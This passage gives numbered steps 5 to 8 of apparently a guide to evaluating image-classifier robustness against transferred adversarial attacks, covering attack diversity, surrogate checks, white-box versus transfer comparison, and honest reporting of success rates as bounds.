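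5. Include attacks that produce different textures, such as an iterative attack with fine, noisy perturbations and a generator with smooth ones. Check that each attack works on its own surrogate, since a failure there makes a low transfer rate uninformative.
6. Compare white-box and transfer results image by image. If transfer succeeds where the white-box attack failed, improve the white-box attack and run it again.
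7. Report the success rate for every surrogate and attack, the best single transfer attack, and accuracy when an image must survive all the attacks. If normalised rates are useful, use the same denominator for every attack.
8. State a low success rate as a bound, for example "no tested attack reduced accuracy below 71% at 4/255", and list the attacks and surrogates behind it.
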